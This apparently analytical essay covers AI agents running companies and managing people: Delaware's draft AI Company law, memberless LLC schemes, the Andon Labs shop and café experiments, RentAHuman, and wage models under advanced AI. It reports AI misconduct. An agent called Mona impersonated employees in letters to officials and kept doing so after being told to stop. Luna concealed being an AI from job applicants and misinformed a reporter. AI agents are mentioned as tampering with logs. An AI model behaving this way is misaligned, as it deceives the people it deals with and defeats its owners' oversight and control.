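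1. A founder sets up an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a piece of software decides.
3. She transfers money or other property to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The software still has no rights, but it can in effect buy a van or hire a courier through the company, which does have rights and is bound by its own rules to follow the software's decisions.

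The weak step is the last one, leaving the LLC without members. Under many state laws, an LLC dissolves after a set period without members, often 90 days. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule, and that where it can't, two LLCs could own each other. A judge might well answer that legislators never meant to allow a company with no people in it.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and was alarmed by it. He expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. He also doubted that governments could stop them, because American states competed to charter companies and generally didn't know who controlled them. In 2023 Daniel Gervais and John Nay took up the idea more favourably in *Science*. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give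 AI agents their own legal identity*, their paper argued that nothing in several states' current laws clearly stops an AI from running a company.

One permissive state might be enough. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions such as who may manage it and whether its owners are liable for its debts. A company formed in a permissive state could therefore register to do business in a strict one and keep its unusual management, though it would still have to obey local law on wages, taxes and road safety.

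The founder could also stay on as a member and never intervene. She would legally own the company while the agent controlled it in practice, and no court would have to rule on whether a company can exist without members. This seems a more likely way for an AI system to end up in control of property, because it only requires the founder to neglect the company.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

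Nay now runs Norm AI, a company that encodes law and regulation into AI systems. In July 2026, he and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced in Fortune (2026) a plan for a new legal entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), in which an AI agent would manage daily affairs. Delaware has far more influence on company law than its size suggests. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

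The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would give the AI agent less legal power than some news coverage suggested. The agent would own nothing, because the property would belong to the company. Each AIC would have one member, either a human being or a Delaware company or trust, and that member would choose the agent. The member could also alter or retrain the agent, inspect every record and dissolve the company at will, and would receive whatever remained after the debts were paid. Only the member could start a lawsuit in the company's name, although the announcement in Fortune said the AIC would sue at the agent's direction.

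An AIC that lost its member would dissolve, so Bayern's route would not work for this type of company. But the draft allows an ordinary Delaware LLC, though not another AIC, to be the member, and it has no rule against an AI agent making that LLC's decisions in practice.

The agent would have to record every action it took. The member would have to put in enough cash, both at the start and later, for the AIC to pay its debts on time and for its assets to exceed its liabilities by a minimum that the Secretary of State would set.

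In return, the member would not be liable for the AIC's debts. The member would lose this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or by letting it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. If the AIC was short of capital when it caused harm, the member could also be liable under ordinary legal principles, for instance because the AIC was merely the member's instrument.

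It is unclear how much protection this leaves. Suppose an AIC with assets of 200,000 loses a lawsuit for 1 million. The member must keep the company's assets above its liabilities, and a creditor can enforce that duty, so on a literal reading the member must now contribute at least 800,000. Limited liability is supposed to prevent exactly this kind of bill. But another clause frees the member from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and a court would have to decide which clause prevails.

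Much of the law depends on what a defendant knew and intended. Under the draft, courts would presume that the agent knew anything it had stored or could derive from its training, and that it intended any consequence a prudent person would have foreseen.

At first, AICs could exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which a committee could exempt applicants from particular state rules. Only organisations could apply, not individuals, and each applicant would have to swear that it could shut down its agent. An AIC could do any lawful business except banking. The sandbox would last 30 months and each test up to 24 months. The Act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it.

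### The case against the draft

Critics mostly object to the protection for owners. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the law professor David Hoffman calls the plan "a solution in search of a problem" and worries about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects the result to be "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Frank Burns, a Delaware legislator, thinks this would encourage companies to use riskier models.

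The law firm Fasken describes a further objection in *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), which is that money is only part of what keeps companies in line. Unlike an AI agent, human managers have jobs they fear losing. They also fear losing their reputations or their freedom, and some have a conscience.

Critics also question the logs, because AI agents tampered with records in recent security incidents. Patrick Callahan, who chairs Delaware's sandbox subcommittee, responded to the incidents by comparing a technical sandbox to a firewall and a regulatory sandbox to a fire code, which nobody scraps after a fire. The distinction is fair, but a regulator would still be relying on a record written by the agent under inspection.

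Supporters argue that AI-run commerce is coming anyway and might otherwise move offshore, beyond American regulators. Delaware also has a financial motive. According to Fasken, company fees and taxes bring in more than $2 billion, about a third of the state's revenue, and Texas and Nevada have begun to win companies away. This competition between states made LoPucki pessimistic.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October. Comer feared that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that he also criticised the secrecy around the state's partnership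 with Norm AI and warned that hidden interests could use the rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents going back to January 2025 and set a deadline of 9 November.

Meyer pointed out that the letter had arrived just before an election (Delaware Public Media, *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). The Democrats then won the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Comer will therefore lose his chairmanship in January, and his successor will decide whether to pursue the matter. The bill was still a draft on 19 November, and Delaware's legislature does not return until January 2027.

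### Splitting one business into many

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, identifies a weakness in any rule that sets a minimum amount of capital for each company. He argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them, each with very little money (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

Suppose every AI-run company must hold at least 100,000 in assets, and an operator runs a fleet of vans through one company with 2 million. A pedestrian injured by one of the vans can claim against the whole 2 million. If the operator splits the fleet among 20 companies with 100,000 each, every company meets the requirement, but the pedestrian can claim against only 100,000.

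Owners split their businesses among several companies to limit liability long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that splitting up the fleet did not alone make him personally liable to an injured man. AI makes this arrangement cheaper because a human no longer has to keep up the paperwork for each company.

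Zucca also worries that many of these entities would run on the same underlying model. Insurance works because most accidents are independent, but one defect in a shared model could cause harm through all 20 companies on the same day, and through other operators' companies. Stricter capital rules may not solve this. Insurance regulators use a 99.5% standard, which requires a company to hold enough capital for all but the worst one in 200 outcomes. If a shared failure is rarer than that, a company gains almost nothing under the rule by preventing it.

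Zucca would therefore add up liability across all entities under common control, and require the model's developer to pay for harm caused by the model's defects and hold capital to cover it. The Delaware draft has neither rule. It allows each AIC only one member, but the same member could have several AICs unless the sandbox committee refused to approve a second.

### American bans on AI personhood

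Other states have gone in the opposite direction. Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI legal personhood, consciousness or both, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, and four have become law:

- **Idaho (2022)** forbids granting personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The text, in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, spares companies and other entities that state law recognised before July 2022.
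- **North Dakota (2023)** prevents government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.
- **Utah (2024)** has the same prohibition.
- **Tennessee (2026)** excludes AI from legal personhood, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). The bill kept AI out of the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person".

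Other proposals were still bills as of June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Oklahoma's House had passed one by 94 votes to 2, and others were pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Ohio's is unusually broad. It would stop AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts, serving as company executives and marrying, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*.

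The four enacted bans would do little to prevent an AI agent from running a company, because the company is the legal person and the agent does not need to be one. Idaho's law does not affect ordinary LLCs, though the state's courts might have to decide whether the same is true of a Delaware AIC, a type of company that did not exist in 2022. Ohio's ban on AI executives and account managers would come much closer to preventing an AI agent from running a company.

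Some supporters of these bills worry more about who is held responsible for harm than about AI masters. Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* reports that the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, Cody Maynard, wants to prevent companies from shifting responsibility for a crash onto their self-driving cars. California addressed this more directly in 2025 with Assembly Bill 316, which bars developers from defending themselves in court by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025).

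### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament once considered legal personhood for robots as a way to compensate people they harmed. In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, it asked the European Commission to study a possible long-term status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

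More than 150 experts objected to the idea in an open letter in 2018, partly because it could let manufacturers escape responsibility. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the people and companies that supply and use AI systems.

### Whom could the courier sue?

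Suppose the warehouse company from the earlier example owes the courier 3,000 in wages. If it is an ordinary company, it is her employer and she can sue it. She cannot sue the AI agent, which has no money and no legal existence of its own. Some American wage laws also let a worker sue a manager who personally controlled her pay, but if the agent withheld the money, there may be no such manager.

If the company is one of Bayern's memberless LLCs, it is still her employer. She can sue it, and a court can seize its bank account. But it has no owner who might fear embarrassment and no director who might fear prison. If the software has already moved the money elsewhere, the company may have nothing left to pay her even if she wins.

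A Delaware AIC in the sandbox probably could not hire a worker directly. The Delaware General Assembly draft would let it test its business only with counterparties, which must be organisations. It could instead contract with a staffing agency, which would employ the worker and pass on the AIC's instructions. If she went unpaid, she would sue the agency, and she could argue that the AIC was also her employer because it directed her work.

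That restriction applies only in the sandbox, so a later, permanent law could drop it and let an AIC employ her directly. She would then sue the AIC, and if it could not pay, she could try, as a creditor, to make the member supply the missing capital. If the member had knowingly used the AIC to underpay her illegally, she could sue the member as well. If the agent had decided on its own to underpay her, and the AIC had enough capital at the time, the member would probably not be liable.

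If a fault in the agent's software had injured her, she could also try suing its developer. In California, the developer could not argue in its defense that the agent had acted on its own.

None of these lawsuits would let her replace the agent. In an AIC only the member could do that, and in a memberless company nobody could without a court order.

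## Do AI agents already hire and manage people?

AI agents already recruit people and give them instructions, though on a small scale and for businesses that humans own. The best-documented case is Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop that opened in April 2026 with an AI agent called Luna as its manager. Andon Labs, an AI research start-up, set up the shop to test whether an agent could run a real business. Much simpler software has directed workers at ordinary firms for years.

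### How Luna opened a shop

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an AI agent that runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit. Luna also had internet access, email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras.

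Luna used these tools to choose the stock and set the prices and opening hours. It found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. These details come from bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

Luna then advertised for staff and interviewed the applicants. Fortune (2026) reports two full-time hires, while Pirate Wires (2026) reports three people, one of them part-time. The advertisement didn't mention that the manager was an AI. RetailWire quotes Luna as explaining that "it would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Luna told applicants if they asked, and one found out only after remarking that the interviewer's camera was off. An applicant who doesn't ask could accept the job without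 knowing that the manager is an AI.

Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs everyone in the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company says that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the pay. As the employer, Andon Labs would also answer for Luna's mistakes. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that the two women Luna hired earned $2 an hour less than the man, which Luna put down to his greater retail experience. If either woman thought the difference was illegal, she could take Andon Labs to court.

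### Toilet seat covers and a shrinking budget

Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It failed to schedule anybody for opening day, and its later scheduling mistakes forced the shop to close for three days. It also falsely told a reporter that the shop sold tea.

The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in around $500 a day to break even and predicted a profit within three months, but its founders thought that unlikely. The founders were right, and by mid-September only $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

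Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell him an Olipop root beer, so he had to pick up a telephone receiver and order it from Luna, the store's AI, which told him the shop didn't sell lollipops.

The clerks do more of the managing than might be expected from Luna's title. One told IEEE Spectrum that he was almost running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept asking a clerk to pick up an electrical cover in the floor, which it mistook for a loose coaster. The clerk who spoke to IEEE Spectrum still considered Luna a decent manager, mainly because it was flexible about time off.

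Another employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity". But Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that workers called the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes the shop as having no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. In September the company opened a waiting list for Pion, the software it uses to run its own experiments, which it says can run any company autonomously. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the company's claims about what Luna can do. There is less reason to doubt its accounts of Luna's mistakes, many of which visiting reporters saw for themselves.

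### The first dismissal

In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company believed this was the first time an AI manager had fired someone. Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a formal warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. But it lost track of the handbook, and for months it only gave the employee reminders and extra training.

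Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna had advised that a conversation would be best, so a human had to have it.

Luna reached its conclusion after its owners had raised the question, and the owners put the decision into effect, so "AI fires worker" overstates what happened. Andon Labs later replayed the situation with other models. The most advanced ones agreed with Luna and weaker ones were more hesitant, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). If the replays included the same prompt, they show how the models judge a case put to them, but are little evidence of whether the models would start dismissing people on their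 own initiative.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have fired the employee much sooner. He also warned that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people might not want to live under such managers. Luna's leniency is not very reassuring, because much of it came from a bad memory, and developers are trying hard to improve the memory of AI agents.

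### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a second business in mid-April, a café in Stockholm whose manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Mona advertised for baristas, screened applicants' CVs, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. The baristas too are formally employees of Andon Labs, and Mona itself "belongs to Andon Labs", according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

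Mona's purchases were no better than Luna's. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. An Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026) says that when the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, but they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put Mona's strangest orders on a shelf for customers to see and called it the Hall of Shame. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

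Mona also wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. The company told Mona to stop, but it did the same thing again under a different employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. This was more serious than the incompetence of ordering too many eggs, because Mona disregarded an instruction from its owner. The owner's ability to instruct Mona is the main reason the baristas count as the company's workers and not Mona's.

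### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for single tasks. An agent can search for workers, post a task and pay through the site, which is supposed to hold the money until the work is done. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers.

The amount of work was far smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. People or programs using the ordinary website had posted 204 of them. The other 99, about a third, came through two software channels, with 52 posted through an interface for other software and 47 through a connection designed for AI agents.

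AI agents may have posted more or less than that third of the tasks on their own initiative, because a person can write a task and send it through a software channel, and a program can operate the website as a person would. One account, named Clawdia, used the agent connection to request an urgent delivery, but Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a human was behind it.

Workers have even less information about whether a poster is a human or an AI agent. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that posted through software channels.

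The 303 tasks offered 12,049 places, since a single task can have places for hundreds of workers, and attracted 50,953 applications. Only 37 tasks were marked as completed. A poster can close a task even if no one has done it, and 35 of the 37 had no record of any worker filling a place.

The paper also claims that 295 of the 303 tasks were at least partly filled. This can't be right, since its own table lists 168 tasks as open and 50 as cancelled. More likely, 295 is the total number of filled places, because the paper later attributes 194 of the 295 to nine tasks. If so, workers had filled about 2.4% of the places, or one place for every 1,800 or so people who had signed up.

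Most tasks paid little. The median offer was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the tasks paid less than $10. One of the researchers applied for a small task, did it and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. RentAHuman shows that software can offer work to strangers at almost no cost, but in its first weeks it had very few jobs for the many people seeking them.

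### Software managers at ordinary firms

Far more people take instructions from software at firms that humans own and run. Researchers call this algorithmic management, in which software does part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, timing them or rating workers. For example, a delivery app might pick the next courier and record her speed. The software need not be an AI agent, and much of it follows fixed rules.

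The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries about these tools (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025). In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The definition includes fairly simple software, so these numbers don't mean that nine in ten American firms have anything like Luna.

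Most of the managers thought the tools they used to manage workers improved their decisions. But many also worried that it was unclear who was accountable when a tool made a mistake, that its logic was hard to follow, and that it didn't adequately protect workers' health.

Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek studied how people respond to being monitored by AI in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024). In some of their experiments, participants thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or what they believed was an AI monitored them. Both groups heard that they weren't producing enough and should try harder. In one study, more than 30% of those under the supposed AI criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7% of those under the human. People who thought an AI was watching also came up with fewer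 ideas. The experiments lasted only a few minutes, and people who work under such software for a year in a warehouse may get used to it or come to hate it. The comparison is still useful because it separates the effect of a non-human monitor from the effect of being watched at all.

Software also influences who gets a job in the first place. In *Mobley v. Workday*, described in *From Hire to Fire*, a man over forty had applied for more than a hundred jobs through systems supplied by Workday, a maker of personnel software, and was rejected every time. He claimed that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. The court let the case proceed as a nationwide collective action but had not decided whether he was right. When many employers use the same supplier's software, being free to apply elsewhere may help an applicant like him less than it seems to.

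Workers can sometimes limit what software may do to them. ClueBot, a program on Wikipedia, judged volunteer editors' changes and sometimes reversed them. When it was approved, it caught about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) studied weeks of public debate about it and found that the editors' objections led its developers to refine its rules, restrict its authority and create a formal way to challenge its decisions. The editors had advantages that most employees lack, since they argued in public with developers who needed their cooperation, and none of them depended on Wikipedia for income.

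### Whom these workers serve

The four tests of service give similar answers for the three kinds of work.

| Worker | Who directs the work? | Who owns the product? | Whose purposes does it advance? | Can the worker leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk at Andon Market | Luna, subject to Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs' | Yes, with the usual cost of losing a job |
| Worker on RentAHuman | Whoever posts the task, possibly an AI agent | The person or firm behind the account | Often unknown to the worker | Yes, by not taking another task |
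| Worker under a firm's software | The software, within rules the firm sets | The firm | The firm's | Usually, though it depends on what other jobs there are |

Only the first column has changed much. Luna directs the clerks, but Andon Labs set the goal of making a profit, owns the stock, and can replace Luna at any time. Luna is in the position of a foreman, and does the job rather badly. Even under Delaware's draft for AI-run companies, the profits would go to a member who could dismiss the agent.

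RentAHuman is the least clear case. If an agent posts a task that its user never asked for, the worker may be advancing a purpose that no human chose. The service would be brief and voluntary, since the worker could turn the task down, and the payment would still come from somebody's account. But the worker would have no way of knowing that the user hadn't asked for the task.

None of these cases is evidence about whether an AI could keep people in its service against their will. Andon Labs deliberately removed that risk by guaranteeing the clerks' wages and keeping the final decision on dismissals. Firms that use algorithmic management sometimes have workers with few alternatives, but human employers benefit from those workers' weak position, as they did before the software.

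The clerks at Andon Market also have some power over Luna, because it can't stock the shelves, unlock the door or stop a shoplifter. If the clerks walked out, the shop would close.

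## Would a superintelligence need human labour?

Luna employs clerks because it has no hands. A superintelligence with good robots would not need human hands, and it would do every job better than any human. It might still gain from employing people because of comparative advantage, a principle economists have understood for two centuries. But the gain might be too small for it to pay workers enough to feed themselves.

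### Hiring someone who is worse at everything

Suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour on either research or errands.

| | Research in an hour | Errands in an hour | Research given up for each errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 units | 20 | 5 units |
| Human | 1 unit | 2 | Half a unit |

The last column is the opportunity cost of an errand, which is the research the AI or the human could have done instead. The AI runs errands ten times as fast, but the human gives up only a tenth as much research for each one. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in errands, meaning a lower opportunity cost than the AI's.

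Both gain if the AI gives the human between half a unit and 5 units of research per errand. At 2 units per errand, she runs two errands in an hour and receives 4 units, when she could have produced only 1 herself. The AI gives up 4 units but saves six minutes, in which it produces 10, so it gains 6 units.

This works because the AI's time is limited, and every errand it runs takes three minutes away from research. Now suppose anyone can run another copy of the AI for $1 an hour. A copy does 20 errands an hour, so each errand costs 5 cents. The human does two an hour, so she can earn at most 10 cents an hour. An employer who pays her 9 cents an hour still saves a penny. But if food and shelter cost her $20 a day, she would have to work more than 200 hours a day at that wage to afford them.

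Comparative advantage allows a trade that benefits both sides, but it doesn't keep the wage above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that it doesn't determine how many jobs there would be or who would get most of the gains.

Still, a copy produces 100 units of research for $1, so the 10 cents would buy ten units, ten times what she could produce in an hour. She would be well off if food became as cheap as research, and much of the argument about wages is about whether it would.

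### How scarce will computing power be?

The best-known optimist is the economics blogger Noah Smith. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may become better than people at everything but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, because AI, unlike people, needs computing power, and the supply is limited at any given time.

In his example, some computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor would produce $200. Using the computing power to see patients would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patients.

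Readers objected that computing power keeps getting cheaper. Smith replied that cheaper AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, which raises the value of AI's best uses and therefore the opportunity cost of using it for anything else. He is right that this cost can't reach zero while people have to choose between uses, but it can become very low. Suppose computing power is so plentiful that another hour of the AI's engineering work is worth only $50. The AI will then see patients too, and if a human doctor needs five hours to do what the AI does in one, the human can charge at most $10 an hour. Smith's argument requires demand for AI to grow roughly as fast as supply, which is possible but doesn't follow from comparative advantage.

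Smith himself also warns that the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until others can't afford food. Humans and AI both need energy, so this could happen if people can turn more energy into more computing power. He points out that agribusiness already takes most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short. He gives two reasons for hope: chip factories are so expensive that energy alone may not produce much more computing power, and most governments would step in before people starved. When he reposted the article in 2026, he stressed that he had only said good jobs were possible, and he recommended legal limits on the energy and land that data centres use.

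That is a sensible policy, but it depends on a government that answers to people. A post-human order might not have one, and artificial persons might own the data centres.

### Wages below subsistence

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) considers an AI that can replace people in all work, including physical work. Each new copy is in effect another worker. If equipment and land stay fixed, each additional worker adds less output than the last. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds, so it falls too.

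How far AI would lower wages depends on what else grows. Suppose labour, equipment and land have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in a standard production function. The wage then varies with the size of the workforce to the power of −0.4 and with the amount of equipment to the power of 0.3. If AI multiplies the workforce by 1,000 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 94%. If equipment also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls by only half, entirely because the amount of land hasn't grown. Better technology that doubled productivity would then restore the wage.

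Barnett thinks technology may well win this race for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, land and energy remain scarce and wages fall, as they did before the Industrial Revolution whenever population outgrew farmland.

Wages once had a floor at the subsistence wage, which just covers what a worker needs to stay alive and able to work. If wages fell below it, people starved, and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up. An AI workforce would remove this floor, because copies of an AI could keep working for any pay that covered their electricity. Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125.

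The argument from physical limits is persuasive about the very distant future, but it is little evidence about 2045, since Barnett himself thinks technology is far from those limits. His nearer date depends on AI multiplying faster than factories and railways. It is unclear whether AI would, because a superintelligence would also be good at planning factories and railways.

People with another source of income can avoid poverty even if their wages fall. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off, partly through investments, even as their wages collapse.

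### What happened to the horses

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. Numbers later recovered to just under 10 million, because richer Americans took up riding for pleasure.

According to Smith, people stopped using horses because the animals took up urban land and human attention, which their owners could use more profitably once they had motor vehicles. Horses could still pull things, and their feed even became cheaper, but as with the 10-cent wage, their work was not worth enough to cover the cost of keeping them.

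The comparison with horses is much weaker as a forecast of what would happen to people. Unlike horses, people have savings and votes, and they buy things from one another. Breeders decided how many horses there would be, whereas people don't disappear when their wages fall. Another common reply is that horses could do only a few jobs, while farm workers replaced by tractors could move to factories and offices. That is less reassuring against a superintelligence, which could learn the new jobs too.

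The recovery in horse numbers is a better guide to the human work that might survive. People may keep paying other people for sport, entertainment and companionship, as they keep horses for riding. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* warns that no law of economics guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one.

People who fear serving artificial persons fear a position closer to that of horses in 1900 than in 1950. Horses in 1900 worked for owners and couldn't leave, but by 1950 hardly anyone wanted their work.

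### Wages can rise until just before they collapse

Two economic models show more exactly how pay could change as AI takes over human work. Neither is a forecast, and both are about AI that can do all human work, which need not be superintelligent.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Over time, machines can do tasks that need more and more computation. In the basic model, a unit of machinery is as productive as a unit of labour at any task machines can do. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

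Automation raises wages at first, because machines produce more and people concentrate on the tasks that only they can do. Eventually too few of those tasks are left to occupy everyone, so some people have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

Workers whose wages are rising can have very little warning of a fall. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, with ten times as much machinery as labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before automation reaches 91%.

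Wages can rise forever if human work contains endlessly harder tasks and machines take them over slowly enough. If there is a hardest task, wages eventually collapse however much people save and invest. When full automation takes 20 years in the simulation, wages grow slightly at first and collapse before the end of that period. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI rapidly automates most tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones, and wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year.

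"Collapse" in this model means that labour is no longer scarce, not that wages fall to zero. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the wage after the collapse is a little over a third of its starting level. That would be a disaster for most households, but the model doesn't include the cost of living, so it can't show whether they would starve.

Two of Korinek and Suh's extensions have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages lose their premium even when some tasks always remain for people. If AI also automates research, better technology can raise wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but do not combine them in one model, so their paper doesn't settle whether Smith or Barnett is right.

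### Paid for the computing power they save

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do any work a human can, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, need not. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, perhaps with people alongside it, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human. In either case, no one can earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them.

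This also explains how the errands example changes when AI becomes plentiful. With one AI, the human bargains with it over a price between half a unit and 5 units of research per errand. With millions of copies, some are running errands anyway, so the price settles at the 5 units that an AI gives up to run one. The human then earns 10 units an hour, the most she could have got in the original bargain. Her wage stays at 10 units while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

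Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers could manage about 10²¹. By those estimates, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, which supports Smith's point about scarcity. If computing power doubled every year, it would take roughly 16 to 23 years to match eight billion brains. But AI may need far less computation than a brain to do a particular job, so comparing computers with brains is a poor way to predict when any one worker will lose her advantage.

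Restrepo also finds that people's total wages can't end up lower than they were before AI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn what they used to earn. If their work were worth less than that outside the zone, the economy would gain by moving them there, and in his model competitive markets have already captured every such gain.

Individual workers can still lose badly, because the result is about the total. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. The people in the zone would need land and energy, and the AI economy might outbid them for both. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited, partly because AI would help supply more of both and partly because people own the land, though the second reason would no longer hold if artificial persons came to own it.

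I think the disagreement with Barnett comes down to whether people can leave with enough land to support themselves. If they can, their wages have a floor no matter what AI can do, but there may be no floor if they have to rent the land from an AI.

Restrepo's title refers to another consequence, that half of all workers could stop working in his AI economy and hardly be missed. If they did so today, the economy would collapse. The clerks at Andon Market can close the shop by walking out, but a worker whose pay exactly matches the cost of replacing her has no such power, and her employer loses nothing by letting her go.

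### A model with no trade at all

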